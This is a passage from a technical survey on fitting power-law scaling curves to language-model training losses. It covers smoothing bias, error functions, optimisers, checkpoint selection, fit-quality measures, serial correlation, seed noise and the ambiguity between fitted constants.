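In the imaginary run, L(D) = 2.0 + 1.0·D^(−0.3), the slope is −0.3·D^(−1.3). With τ = 0.5 billion tokens, −τL′ is 0.0185 nats at 5 billion tokens and 0.0009 at 50 billion. The table gives the full error, including the smaller terms, in thousandths of a nat:

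| Filter | At 5 billion tokens | At 50 billion | At 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, τ = 0.5 billion | 22 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Centred window, 1 billion wide | 0.4 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| Trailing window, D/1.2 to D | 17 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Centred window, 5% either side | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The exponential average and the 1-billion-token centred window remove the same amount of independent noise, but at 5 billion tokens the exponential average has about fifty times the error of the centred window.

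This error occurs mostly early in the run, so it makes the curve look steeper than it is. Fitting a power law with a floor exactly to the exponentially averaged losses at 5, 50 and 500 billion tokens gives an exponent of 0.326 and a floor of 2.016, while the true values are 0.300 and 2.000. From 50 billion tokens onwards, the error is no larger than the sampling error of a good validation set, so a fit that starts there is much safer.

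Moving the smoothed curve back by τ corrects most of the lag, reducing the error at 5 billion tokens from 0.022 to about 0.001 nats. Porian and colleagues' 10-step shift is the same correction on a smaller scale. Alternatively, a researcher can fit the shifted power law from the previous section. Its offset D₀ would account for the lag with a value of about −τ, but would then no longer measure the effect of the warmup alone.

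When the window grows in proportion to D, averaging multiplies D^(−α) by the same constant at every D. The trailing window in the table raises the excess loss by 2.7% throughout, so smoothing changes the coefficient A of a power law with a floor but not its exponent or floor.

Smoothing does shift the position of a break, however. The centre of Mircea and colleagues' window is about 8% behind the current step, so a break appears about 9% too late. This is a shift of 0.09 in the natural logarithm of the step, two to four times the standard errors they report for most of their models. The shift is about the same for every model size, so it should have little effect on comparisons between sizes.

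All these calculations assume that the curve bends gently, but the loss can drop suddenly when a learning-rate decay begins, and any wide window rounds off the corner. At the end of a run, a centred window has no later steps to include, so it becomes a trailing one. If the loss is still falling quickly, the smoothed final loss will be too high.

### Why a smoothed fit looks better

The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in the losses that the formula explains. Noise counts as unexplained variation, so removing it raises R² even if the formula stays the same.

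Suppose someone measures the loss of the imaginary run at every step between 50 and 400 billion tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 nats. The correct formula has an R² of 0.34, because the true loss falls by only 0.14 nats over this range. An exponential average with β = 0.99 reduces the noise to 0.0035 nats and raises the same formula's R² to 0.99. A slightly wrong formula's R² would improve almost as much, so R² values from smoothed and raw curves are not comparable.

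Smoothing also makes neighbouring residuals similar, because neighbouring averages contain mostly the same measurements. With β = 0.99, the noise in adjacent points has a correlation of 0.99, and even points 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.37. Standard fitting software treats the residuals as independent. In the example, it would report standard errors about fourteen times smaller than without smoothing, although smoothing adds no information about the exponent or the floor. Tests of residual correlation would also detect correlation that the filter created.

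The same problem limits how far we can trust the standard errors of about 1% that Mircea and colleagues report for their constants. Their runs lasted 262,144 steps, so only about 68 of their windows fit without overlapping. If their fits used more points than that, the reported standard errors are too small.

A least-squares fit averages out noise, so smoothing beforehand usually adds little. Smoothing helps more when the next step is nonlinear, such as picking the lowest loss among several runs or taking the logarithm of the excess loss. With an excess of 0.15 nats and noise of 0.05, the average logarithm is about 0.06 too low, which makes the excess seem 6% smaller. Smoothing first almost eliminates this error.

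### What to report

Li and colleagues found that only 29 of the 51 papers they surveyed explain how they obtained losses from their checkpoints. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a steep early curve comes from the model or from the smoothing filter.

A paper should publish the raw losses so that nobody has to recover them from a figure, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with the Chinchilla data. It should also report the type of filter, its width in tokens, any shift, and how the filter treats the two ends of the run. For a training loss, it should include the logging interval, because the logged values may already be averages.

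Researchers should report the fitted constants from both the raw points and the smoothed curve, with R² calculated against the raw points in both cases. If the exponent or floor differs between the two fits by more than its uncertainty, they can try a narrower or centred window, or start the fit later. If neither does, they can fit the raw points and use smoothing only in the plots.

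## Which checkpoints should enter the fit, and how are the parameters estimated?

With the losses ready, raw or smoothed, researchers still have to choose which checkpoints to fit and how to find the constants. For a power law with a floor, the usual procedure is:

1. Choose the fitting window, the range of tokens from which to take checkpoints.
2. Choose how to space the checkpoints within the window.
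3. Take the natural logarithm of each measured loss.
4. Choose an error function. It gives each checkpoint a penalty that depends on r, the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the measured loss.
5. Pick many combinations of starting values for E, A and α. From each one, run an optimiser that adjusts the constants to reduce the total penalty.
6. Keep the constants with the lowest total.

Steps 3 to 6 come from Hoffmann and colleagues. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes them as the standard approach to fitting scaling laws.

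### Squared error or Huber loss

Taking logarithms makes the errors relative, so r = 0.01 means the prediction is about 1% too high. Over most of a run, this has little effect on how much each checkpoint's error counts. In OPEN-1B, the squared penalty for an error of 0.01 nats at 10 billion tokens, where the loss was 3.09, is 70% of the penalty for the same error at the end, where the loss was 2.58.

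The simplest penalty is the squared error, ½r². A checkpoint ten times as far from the curve gets a hundred times the penalty, so a single loss spike can shift the whole fit. The Huber loss limits this effect by growing more slowly beyond a threshold δ:

H(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ δ

H(r) = δ·(|r| − ½δ) if |r| > δ

Suppose that most checkpoints near a loss of 2.6 lie 0.002 nats from the curve and one lies 0.02 nats away. Squared error gives the outlier ten times as much influence on the fit as each of the others, whereas the Huber loss, applied to log loss with the usual δ = 0.001, gives it only 1.3 times as much.

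At a loss of 2.6, this threshold equals 0.0026 nats, slightly more than the sampling error of Porian and colleagues' validation losses. Clean checkpoints therefore mostly get the squared penalty. Raw training losses with a noise of 0.05 nats nearly all lie farther from the curve than the threshold, where every point has the same influence on the fit regardless of its distance. The fitted curve then behaves like a median of the points instead of a mean.

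Hoffmann and colleagues found that raising δ above 0.001 made the fit overfit the low-compute runs and predict larger runs poorly, while lowering it made no difference. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried values from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and also found 0.001 best, judging by R². *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 0.05, which corresponds to 0.13 nats at a loss of 2.6. On a loss trajectory, a δ that large would be almost equivalent to using squared error.

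Li and colleagues fitted the same data with four error functions: squared error, absolute error, and the Huber loss with and without logarithms. Changing the error function affected the fitted laws less than changing most other choices did, but the amounts of training data the laws recommended still varied widely.

### Finding the lowest total

L-BFGS is an optimiser that uses the slopes at its last few steps to estimate how the total penalty curves, then uses that estimate to choose its next step. Non-linear least squares approximates the formula near the current constants by one that is linear in the constants, solves the resulting problem and repeats.

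*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* fitted the same data in two ways, by minimising the Huber loss with L-BFGS and by non-linear least squares. In units of 10⁻⁵, the average Huber loss on the fitted runs was 0.8 for L-BFGS and 0.9 for least squares. On held-out runs it was 9.0 and 10.6 in one test, and 9.8 and 9.9 in another. This metric slightly favours L-BFGS, which minimised the Huber loss directly. Choshen and colleagues preferred non-linear least squares because L-BFGS was slow and often failed to converge, although it gave similar results when it did converge.

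Both methods can stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the constants increases the penalty but a distant combination would give a lower one. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists the usual remedies: starting from every point on a grid of hundreds or thousands, from a random sample of those points, from the single best point on a coarse grid, or from previously published constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points for their five constants. The same grid has 150 points when limited to the three constants of a single run.

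Starting the optimiser from published constants is risky. When Li and colleagues did this with the reconstructed Chinchilla data, it returned almost exactly the published law, even though the full grid led to a lower penalty. A large grid can also miss the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei used an algorithm that can prove the lowest possible penalty. It divides the possible constants into boxes and discards any box that cannot contain the best fit. On four published datasets, the best result from a grid of 3,125 starting points had a penalty 2 to 180% above the minimum. On one of them, a grid of only 32 points reached a lower penalty than the larger grid.

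A fit can also go wrong because the optimiser stops too early. Besiroglu and colleagues report that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses instead of adding them. Each loss is tiny (an error exactly at the threshold has a Huber loss of 0.0000005), so the average was small enough that the optimiser stopped while the constants could still improve. Adding the losses, or multiplying the average by a large number, prevents this.

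The units of D also affect how easily the parameters can be estimated. If D counts single tokens, A is the excess loss after one token, far outside the data. Raising α by 0.01 then requires a 29% larger A to keep the excess loss at 100 billion tokens the same. Many very different pairs of A and α therefore fit almost equally well, which slows the optimiser. *Practical Scaling Laws* avoids this by dividing each variable by its geometric mean. For a window from 5 to 400 billion tokens, that mean is 45 billion, so A becomes the excess loss in the middle of the data.

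The choice of units also affects how much rounding the exponent changes the data term. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that rounding Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. If D were measured in billions of tokens, the same rounding would raise it by only about 2%.

Many researchers fit the logarithms of E and A, which keeps both positive, while others set explicit limits. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) allows floors from 0 to 10 and exponents from 0.01 to 2. In its law for repeated data, one constant often ended exactly at its lower limit of 0.1, because changing it hardly affected the penalty. Such a value reflects the chosen limit and is not an estimate.

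A single run can be fitted more simply by minimizing the squared error of the loss itself, without logarithms. Linear regression then gives the best E and A for any fixed α, so a computer can search the plausible range of α in small steps and keep the best fit, without starting points. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut for a more complicated law.

Even the true minimum does not settle the forecast, since fits with nearly equal penalties can extrapolate very differently.

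### The window and the spacing

The early checkpoints do not follow the power law, so most researchers leave some of them out. But starting the fit late removes the steepest part of the curve, which is the most useful part for separating the exponent from the floor. In the imaginary run, L(D) = 2.0 + 1.0·D^(−0.3) with D in billions, the loss falls by 0.45 nats between 5 and 400 billion tokens, but only 0.14 of that comes after 50 billion. Starting at 50 billion instead of 5 billion makes the standard error of the exponent more than six times as large, given the same number of log-spaced checkpoints and the same independent noise.

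The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much each part of the window counts in the fit. Training software usually saves checkpoints at equal intervals, which makes the fit follow the late part of the loss curve. Between 5 and 400 billion tokens, 51% of evenly spaced checkpoints come after 200 billion and only 9% come before 40 billion. Log spacing gives much more weight to the early part of the curve, with 16% of checkpoints after 200 billion and 47% before 40 billion.

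If the formula were exactly right, it would be better to space a fixed number of checkpoints logarithmically than evenly. In the imaginary run, log spacing makes the standard error of the exponent about a third smaller. But real curves deviate from the formula at both ends. With log spacing, the early transient has more influence on the fit and can distort the exponent, while with even spacing the learning-rate decay can do the same. Someone who already has hundreds of evenly spaced checkpoints also loses information by keeping only a few, though less than in proportion to the number discarded, because neighbouring errors are correlated. Weighting each checkpoint by 1/D has the same effect as log spacing and keeps them all.

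A researcher can check how much these choices matter by repeating the fit with both spacings and several starting points for the window. If the exponent keeps rising or falling as the window starts later, the formula does not describe the whole window.

### Do intermediate checkpoints help?

Choshen and colleagues tested the choice of checkpoints on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families, covering 1.9 million training steps, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. Models in a family differ only in size and amount of training. For each family, they set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla form to the smaller ones and predicted the largest model's late losses. They measured the average prediction error as a percentage of the loss.

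Laws fitted to checkpoints from throughout training were substantially more accurate than laws fitted only to the end of each run. Checkpoints from the very beginning, where the loss spiked and rose more often, were an exception. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15% to 4–10%. Excluding fewer tokens gave noisier results, and excluding more made little difference.

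These errors are large compared with the changes in loss late in a run. Choshen and colleagues say the best error they typically obtained was 4%. At a loss of 2.6, that is 0.10 nats, while OPEN-1B's held-out loss fell by 0.12 nats over its last 300 billion tokens. The laws are still useful for comparing models that differ a lot. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

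Choshen and colleagues also asked whether the early part of a run can predict the run's final loss. Model size doesn't change during a run, so they set the constants in the model-size term to published values and extrapolated only in the number of tokens. Reliable predictions required up to 30% of the run, or 120 billion tokens for OPEN-1B. At that point, a cosine schedule that decays to a tenth of the peak learning rate is still at 81% of the peak. The fit therefore contains very little information about how the remaining decay will affect the loss.

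They also suggest that scaling laws may need fewer constants. Across the families, three principal components, each a weighted combination of the five fitted constants, explained 99.49% of the variance. The coefficient and exponent for model size lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, as did the pair for tokens. Several families deviated from these patterns, including four trained on multiple passes over the same text.

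The choice of units could produce much of this pattern. Choshen and colleagues write the data term as e^B/D^β, with D in single tokens. Near 100 billion tokens, the logarithm of this term is B − 25.3β. If two families have the same excess loss there but their exponents differ by 0.1, their values of B must differ by 2.5. Halving the excess loss with the exponent fixed would change B by only 0.7. The points would therefore lie near a line even if every family needed both constants. To see whether one constant is unnecessary, researchers would have to fix it and check whether predictions get worse.

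### Why Li and colleagues found a less reliable benefit

Li and colleagues' survey shows how hard it is to compare studies on this question. Of the 51 papers they reviewed, 45 give a quantified scaling law, but only 28 describe the curve fitting and 19 provide analysis code. More than half omit important details of the fit, such as the optimiser or the error function.

In their own experiment, they fitted the Chinchilla form to two sets of models, one they had trained themselves and one from Porian and colleagues. They compared five selections: final checkpoints only, all checkpoints, and all checkpoints except those from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. Including intermediate checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and brought them closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' law, but the benefit was unreliable and depended on other fitting choices.

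The two studies started with different information. Every model in a family like Pythia trains on the same number of tokens, so only intermediate checkpoints can show how loss depends on D. Li and colleagues trained each of their seven smallest model sizes for eight to eleven different lengths, so their final losses already covered a wide range of D, and intermediate checkpoints had less to add.

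Their runs were also very short. The longest lasted 20,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, and most lasted 1,500 steps or fewer. Only five of the 74 combinations of size and length went past 10 billion tokens, so Choshen and colleagues' cut-off would have removed nearly all the data. Removing the first 10% of each run instead would have left in most of the shortest run's warmup, which took 50 steps, half of that run.

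The studies also measured success differently. Choshen and colleagues checked predictions against the losses of a model they had left out of the fit. Li and colleagues checked whether the fitted law resembled those in earlier papers, mainly Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Besiroglu and colleagues found that law's constants to be inaccurate, and a fit can move away from it and still predict loss better. For a single run, Choshen and colleagues' result is more relevant, because the run's checkpoints are the only data on how its loss depends on tokens.

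### Does the undecayed learning rate bias the fit?

Many researchers object to using mid-run checkpoints because their losses are higher than those of models that finished training at the same token count. They train a separate model for each token count instead. The gap in loss shrinks towards the end of a cosine schedule, so it changes the shape of the loss curve as well as its height.

The effect on the constants can be large. Suppose finished runs follow the same law as the imaginary run, and training at the peak learning rate adds 0.05 nats to the loss. This addition shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, which a cosine schedule lowers to zero at 400 billion tokens. A power law with a floor that passes through the losses at 10, 63 and 400 billion tokens then has an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.30, and a floor of 1.55 instead of 2.0. It predicts a loss of 2.00 nats for a finished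 run of 4 trillion tokens, while the true loss is 2.08.

That error is 3.8%, about as large as Choshen and colleagues' best typical error. Their results show that intermediate checkpoints can add enough information to improve rough predictions despite the bias, but their tests were too coarse to show that the bias is negligible. They acknowledge that they ignored the schedule and suggest that this may be why the early checkpoints fit poorly.

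Bu and colleagues offer a partial reply to the objection. They compare runs of different sizes at the same fraction of training, such as halfway, so that every checkpoint is at the same point in its schedule. In their law, the loss at fraction x is

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x))·L₀ + Φ(x)·(E + A·C^(−α))

C is the compute of the complete run and L₀ is a fitted constant. Φ(x) describes the shape of the trajectory and equals 1 at the end. At any fixed x, Φ(x) is a constant, so it changes the floor and the coefficient but not the exponent. Fits at several fractions of training all had an exponent of 0.091 and an R² above 0.997.

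This supports using undecayed checkpoints to estimate how loss falls with compute across runs, provided that every run has the same schedule shape and the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Bu and colleagues also reduce the peak learning rate for longer runs. The argument does not justify an exponent fitted to a single cosine run, because x and therefore Φ(x) change from one checkpoint to the next.

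In a single run, researchers can avoid most of the bias by fitting only checkpoints from a constant-rate phase, where the undecayed learning rate mainly raises the loss floor. They can also decay the learning rate on several branches and fit only the finished models. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) does this with five decayed points for each combination of four model sizes and six learning rates. The losses are then comparable, but a wrong formula is hard to detect when three constants are fitted to five points. Laws that correct for the schedule can use all the checkpoints, but they have extra constants to fit.

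## How is the quality of a fit judged?

An optimiser will return constants for any formula, including a wrong one, so the quality of a fit has to be checked separately. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how well a scaling law fits, and have paid even less attention to how well it predicts the loss of larger models. The common measures, described below, can give very different impressions of the same curve.

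### Measures of error

All the ways of judging a fit start from the residuals, which are the measured losses minus the fitted ones. The table gives the residuals of two curves for OPEN-1B's held-out losses. The first curve is the power law published by Donaghy and colleagues, which has no floor. The second is a power law with a floor that passes close to the same nine points.

| Tokens (billions) | Held-out loss | Residual from 3.44·D^(−0.050) | Residual from 2.43 + 1.66·D^(−0.40) |
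|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.09 | +0.024 | −0.001 |
| 50 | 2.78 | −0.049 | +0.003 |
| 100 | 2.70 | −0.032 | +0.007 |
| 150 | 2.65 | −0.028 | −0.004 |
| 200 | 2.63 | −0.009 | +0.001 |
| 250 | 2.61 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| 300 | 2.60 | +0.014 | 0.000 |
| 350 | 2.59 | +0.023 | +0.001 |
| 400 | 2.58 | +0.030 | −0.001 |

With e for a residual, L for a measured loss and L̄ for the mean of the measured losses, the usual measures are:

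| Measure | Definition | Without floor | With floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 − Σe²/Σ(L − L̄)² | 0.969 | 0.9996 |
| Mean absolute error | mean of e, ignoring signs | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Root mean square error (RMSE) | √(mean of e²) | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Mean relative error | mean of e/L, ignoring signs | 0.86% | 0.08% |
| Worst-case error | largest e/L, ignoring signs | 1.8% | 0.26% |

Mean absolute error counts every nat of error equally, so a curve that is close to most checkpoints can score well even if it misses a few badly. RMSE gives large misses extra weight, as the squared-error penalty does in fitting. Relative error makes it easier to compare fits across datasets with different typical losses. The worst-case error shows whether a formula fails at some stage of the run, such as the start of learning-rate decay, but a single loss spike can determine this error.

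These measures can rank formulas differently. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared several variants of a law that includes the learning rate schedule. One variant had a lower mean absolute error than another (0.0044 against 0.0046) but a higher RMSE (0.0057 against 0.0053).

None of the five measures shows whether a curve is too high or too low. Choshen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their relative error. If the laws fitted to two designs are both 3% too high, they may still rank the designs correctly, but if one is 3% too high and the other 3% too low, they could reverse the order. Averaging the signed residuals shows whether a curve is too high or too low on average.

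### Why a high R² is weak evidence

R² compares the errors of the formula with the errors of a horizontal line at the mean loss. It can also be written as

R² = 1 − (RMSE/s)²

where s is the standard deviation of the measured losses. Suppose the losses over a whole run have a standard deviation of 0.25 nats. A formula with an RMSE of 0.01 then has an R² of 0.998. Over a late stretch where the losses vary by only 0.015, the same RMSE gives an R² of 0.56. The formula is equally accurate in both cases, but the steep early part of the run makes it easy to beat a horizontal line.

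OPEN-1B shows the same effect. The curve without a floor has an R² of 0.969 over all nine rows, but about −0.2 over the last five. A negative value means that a horizontal line would have fitted those five losses better. Rounding in the published constants affects the −0.2 figure, but could not raise it above about 0.3.

Many papers still treat a high R² as confirmation of a power law. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, reports values above 0.98 for two optimisers and concludes that a power law fits the results for both excellently. For ordinary gradient descent, R² fell from 0.985 to 0.251 as the exponent approached zero. The paper attributes this drop to a bend in the curve, which may well be part of the reason, but R² would fall even without a bend because a nearly flat curve has little variation to explain.

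### What the residuals show

A plot of the residuals against log tokens is usually more informative than any single number. If the formula is right, the points scatter around zero without a pattern. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) makes the general point that a pattern in the residuals can mean the formula is wrong even when R² is high.

The residuals of the curve fitted without a floor again show the pattern that a missing floor produces. They reach 0.049 nats, many times the sampling error of Porian and colleagues' validation set, so the pattern is caused by the formula, not by noise. With a floor, the RMSE is about 0.003 nats, the amount that rounding the losses to two decimals would produce on its own.

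Other faults also show up in the residuals. If the residuals become steadily more negative near the end of the run, the loss is falling faster than the formula predicts, often because the learning rate is decaying. Wider scatter early in the run means the noise is not constant, so a fit that weights all checkpoints equally gives too much weight to the noisy ones.

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used residuals to compare pairs of runs. They raised and lowered the learning rate and the size of the weights together in cycles, keeping their ratio the same as in a reference run. The mean absolute difference in loss grew from 0.0028 nats with two cycles to 0.0075 with 32. The residual plot showed the difference oscillating around zero in time with the cycles, which indicated that the runs were not drifting apart.

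### A thousand checkpoints are not a thousand observations

*Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) explains that fitting a power law by least squares on logarithmic axes gives maximum-likelihood estimates of its constants only if the points are independent and scatter around the line with a normal distribution of the same width everywhere.

Errors at neighbouring checkpoints from one run tend to be alike, so they are not independent. This is called serial correlation. A wrong formula also produces it, because the fitted curve then stays above or below the data for long stretches. Smoothing the loss increases it further.

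If the correlation between neighbouring errors is ρ and fades geometrically with distance, n checkpoints determine an average about as precisely as

n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a thousand checkpoints are worth about 53, so standard errors that ignore the correlation are more than four times too small. With ρ = 0.99, they are worth only five. Saving checkpoints more often raises n, but it raises ρ as well, so the precision hardly improves.

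Block resampling gives more realistic intervals:

1. Fit the formula and calculate the residuals.
2. Cut them into blocks of consecutive checkpoints, each long enough that errors in different blocks are nearly independent.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until there are as many residuals as before.
4. Add them to the fitted curve and fit the formula again.
5. Repeat this about a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each constant.

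Drawing whole blocks preserves the correlation within them. If the blocks are too short, the intervals will be too narrow, so it helps to try several lengths. OPEN-1B's roughly 800 checkpoints would make 20 blocks of 40. Every refit must also converge. Mlodozeniec and Frei recall that the confidence intervals of the original Chinchilla fit were implausibly narrow because the optimiser had stopped too early during resampling.

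Resampling a single run cannot show how much another run would differ. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* fine-tuned several models with different seeds at each size and resampled from all of them a thousand times, so its intervals include the variation between seeds.

### Formulas with different numbers of constants

Adding a constant to a formula can never worsen its best least-squares fit, because the optimiser can always set the new constant to a value that has no effect. A broken power law will therefore fit at least as closely as a power law with a floor. To compare them fairly, researchers can add a penalty for each constant. Two common criteria are

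AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln n

where S is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of constants. The formula with the lower value is preferred. For OPEN-1B's nine losses, adding a floor lowers the first term by about 39, even if the power law without a floor is refitted to the same points. The extra constant costs only 2 under AIC and 2.2 under BIC, so the floor is well worth including.

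When two formulas fit almost equally well, serial correlation can change which one the criteria favour. Suppose an extra constant reduces S by 1% in a fit to a thousand checkpoints. The first term falls by 10, which exceeds the added penalty of 2 or 6.9, so both criteria favour the longer formula. If those checkpoints are equivalent to only 53 independent ones, the first term falls by about 0.5 and both criteria favour the shorter formula.

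The penalty is unnecessary when the curves being compared have the same number of constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared a power law with a floor to an exponential curve with a floor, a + b·e^(−cx), using the ratio of their mean squared errors. Such a test shows only that the power law fits better than one particular alternative. The same paper found that power laws fit the losses of models trained on random walks nearly as well as those of models trained on natural language, and sometimes better. A close fit is therefore weak evidence of what produced the curve.

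### Seed noise as a yardstick

The natural way to judge an RMSE of 0.005 nats is to compare it with seed noise, the variation in loss between runs that differ only in their random seed. No formula that ignores the seed can predict new runs with a smaller error than this noise on average.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured seed noise separately from the error caused by a finite validation set. It estimated the variance of that error from the spread of losses over individual validation sequences, then subtracted it from the variance between runs. Seed noise accounted for most of the variance in a test with a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. Seed noise was up to three times larger at high learning rates or small batch sizes, so an estimate from one configuration may not apply to another.

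The variation between runs also depends on the type of loss. Luo and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter model with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0007 nats in the final loss, which they treat as a lower limit on prediction error. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared the smoothed training losses of a 124-million-parameter model over the whole run after warmup. Two runs differed by 0.011 nats on average if only the initialisation changed, and by 0.016 if only the data order changed. Part of the 0.016 arises because the two runs train on different batches of text at each step. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also observe that studies of optimisers routinely treat differences of about 0.01 nats as meaningful, though no threshold suits every configuration.

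Qiu and colleagues used the variation between seeds to judge how closely rescaled loss curves from models of different sizes matched. The differences between the curves came mostly from the seeds, and model size accounted for little of them.

A formula fitted to a single run can have residuals smaller than the seed noise, because its constants also fit whatever made that run's loss unusually high or low throughout. If two formulas have RMSEs of 0.001 and 0.002 nats on one run, and the losses of repeated runs differ by 0.01 nats, the first formula may describe that run better. That doesn't show that it will predict the next run better.

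### Testing on data outside the fit

The optimiser adjusts the constants to make the residuals small, so the residuals tend to make the formula look better than it is. A stricter test is to predict losses that were not used in the fit. Li and colleagues found that most of the 51 papers in their survey did not report validating their law in any meaningful way. Most of the rest validated it by extrapolating to larger models.

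Holding out the last part of the run tests a fit better than holding out randomly chosen checkpoints, because the formula has to extrapolate. When the checkpoints are random, the fit still includes their neighbours on either side, and almost any smooth curve will predict the held-out losses well. R² is a poor measure of extrapolation to the end of the run because late losses vary so little. RMSE or relative error is more useful.

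Predicting a whole run is harder still, because the new run has its own seed. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which fits laws for models that can look up documents, reports both the error from ordinary cross-validation and the error when all of one model's data are left out. Even the second check can miss a model with an unusually good or bad seed, as Choshen and colleagues found when they cross-validated on the smaller models in a family.

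Repeating a test also measures only the variation caused by what changes between repeats. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* compares experimental designs by their R² on held-out runs, using 30 seeds for each fit, but those seeds change only the starting points of the fitting optimiser. Every language model was trained once, with the same seed, so the spread of the results measures how stable the fitting is but not how much the loss varies between training seeds.

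### The floor and the exponent can compensate for each other

Even a good result on held-out checkpoints may leave the constants uncertain. The imaginary run follows L(D) = 2.0 + 1.0·D^(−0.3), with D in billions of tokens. Compare it with a rival that has a lower floor and a smaller exponent, 1.9 + 1.029·D^(−0.2335):

| D (billions) | Imaginary run | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.929 | 0.071 |
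| 10 | 2.501 | 2.501 | under 0.001 |
| 32 | 2.355 | 2.359 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 2.251 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2.126 | 2.105 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 2.063 | 2.020 | 0.043 |

Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, the rival curve and the true curve differ by less than 0.005 nats. The rival curve has an R² of 0.998 against the true losses in that range, although its floor is wrong by 0.1. At 10 trillion tokens, the gap is 0.043 nats. It looks much larger when measured in training tokens, because the rival curve reaches a loss of 2.063 after about 2.7 trillion tokens and the true curve reaches it only after 10 trillion.

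To see why this happens, let x be the excess loss in the middle of the fitting window and u the distance from the middle in ln D. Near the middle,

L ≈ (E + x) − αx·u + ½α²x·u²

The data determine the height E + x and the slope αx quite precisely, but many combinations of E, x and α give the same height and slope, and only the curvature α²x distinguishes them. In the middle of this window, the two fits have heights of 2.355 and 2.359 and slopes of 0.106 and 0.107, but curvatures of 0.032 and 0.025. A lower floor E leaves more excess loss x, so a smaller exponent α gives the same slope.

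Noise easily hides this difference in curvature. If we hold the floor at 1.9 and refit the other two constants, the remaining misfit is only about 0.0014 nats. With independent noise of 0.005 nats, we would need roughly 50 checkpoints to favour the true floor by two standard errors. OPEN-1B has about 190 checkpoints in this range, but if the noise in successive checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to only ten independent ones.

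A wider window helps because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance from the window's middle. The rival would be off by 0.071 nats at 1 billion tokens, but real losses seldom follow the power law that early. OPEN-1B's nine losses have the same problem. A floor of 2.38 with an exponent of 0.35 fits them almost as well as the 2.43 and 0.40 in the table above, and the falling learning rate may have distorted both. Leaving out the floor has the largest effect on the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that this can make the exponent too small by a factor of more than two.

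### Measuring the ambiguity

Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a way to find the full range of forecasts from fits nearly as good as the best one. They borrow the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models fit the same data equally well.

The method extends the search for the lowest penalty, in which each box covers a range of values for every constant. To judge a whole box at once, it rewrites each power-law term A·x^(−α) as C·r^s, where C is the size of the term at the smallest x in the data, r = e^(−α), and s = ln(x/x_min). Raising E, C or r then never lowers a prediction, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions for each measured loss. If a measurement lies outside that range, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up the penalties for these minimum errors gives a lower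 limit on the penalty of any fit in the box.

This limit shows which boxes to discard. To find the highest forecast, the algorithm keeps splitting the box with the highest possible prediction until it reaches one where every fit is good enough. To find the lowest forecast, it splits the box with the lowest possible prediction instead.

The first test used ten artificial losses with 2% noise and a power law with a floor. Two fits had penalties within 0.12% of each other, but at 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. At that compute, predicted losses ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 among all fits with penalties within 1% of the lowest.

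Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data in this example to be ambiguous, so it shows only what can happen. The true curve consists of two power laws with different exponents and no floor. It gives a loss of about 0.045 at the target, well below the bottom of the range. The range covers uncertainty about the constants in the fitted formula but not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

They then used four published collections of training runs:

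| Collection | Runs fitted | Training compute (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's runs on the DCLM text corpus | 149 | 1.05·10¹⁸ to 3.83·10²² |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.28·10¹⁸ to 3.64·10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla, recovered from figures | 123 | 6·10¹⁸ to 3·10²¹ |
| Llama 3, recovered from figures | 133 | 6·10¹⁸ to 1·10²² |

For each collection, they fitted the five-constant Chinchilla form in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other fits, with the same or a lower penalty, that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection.

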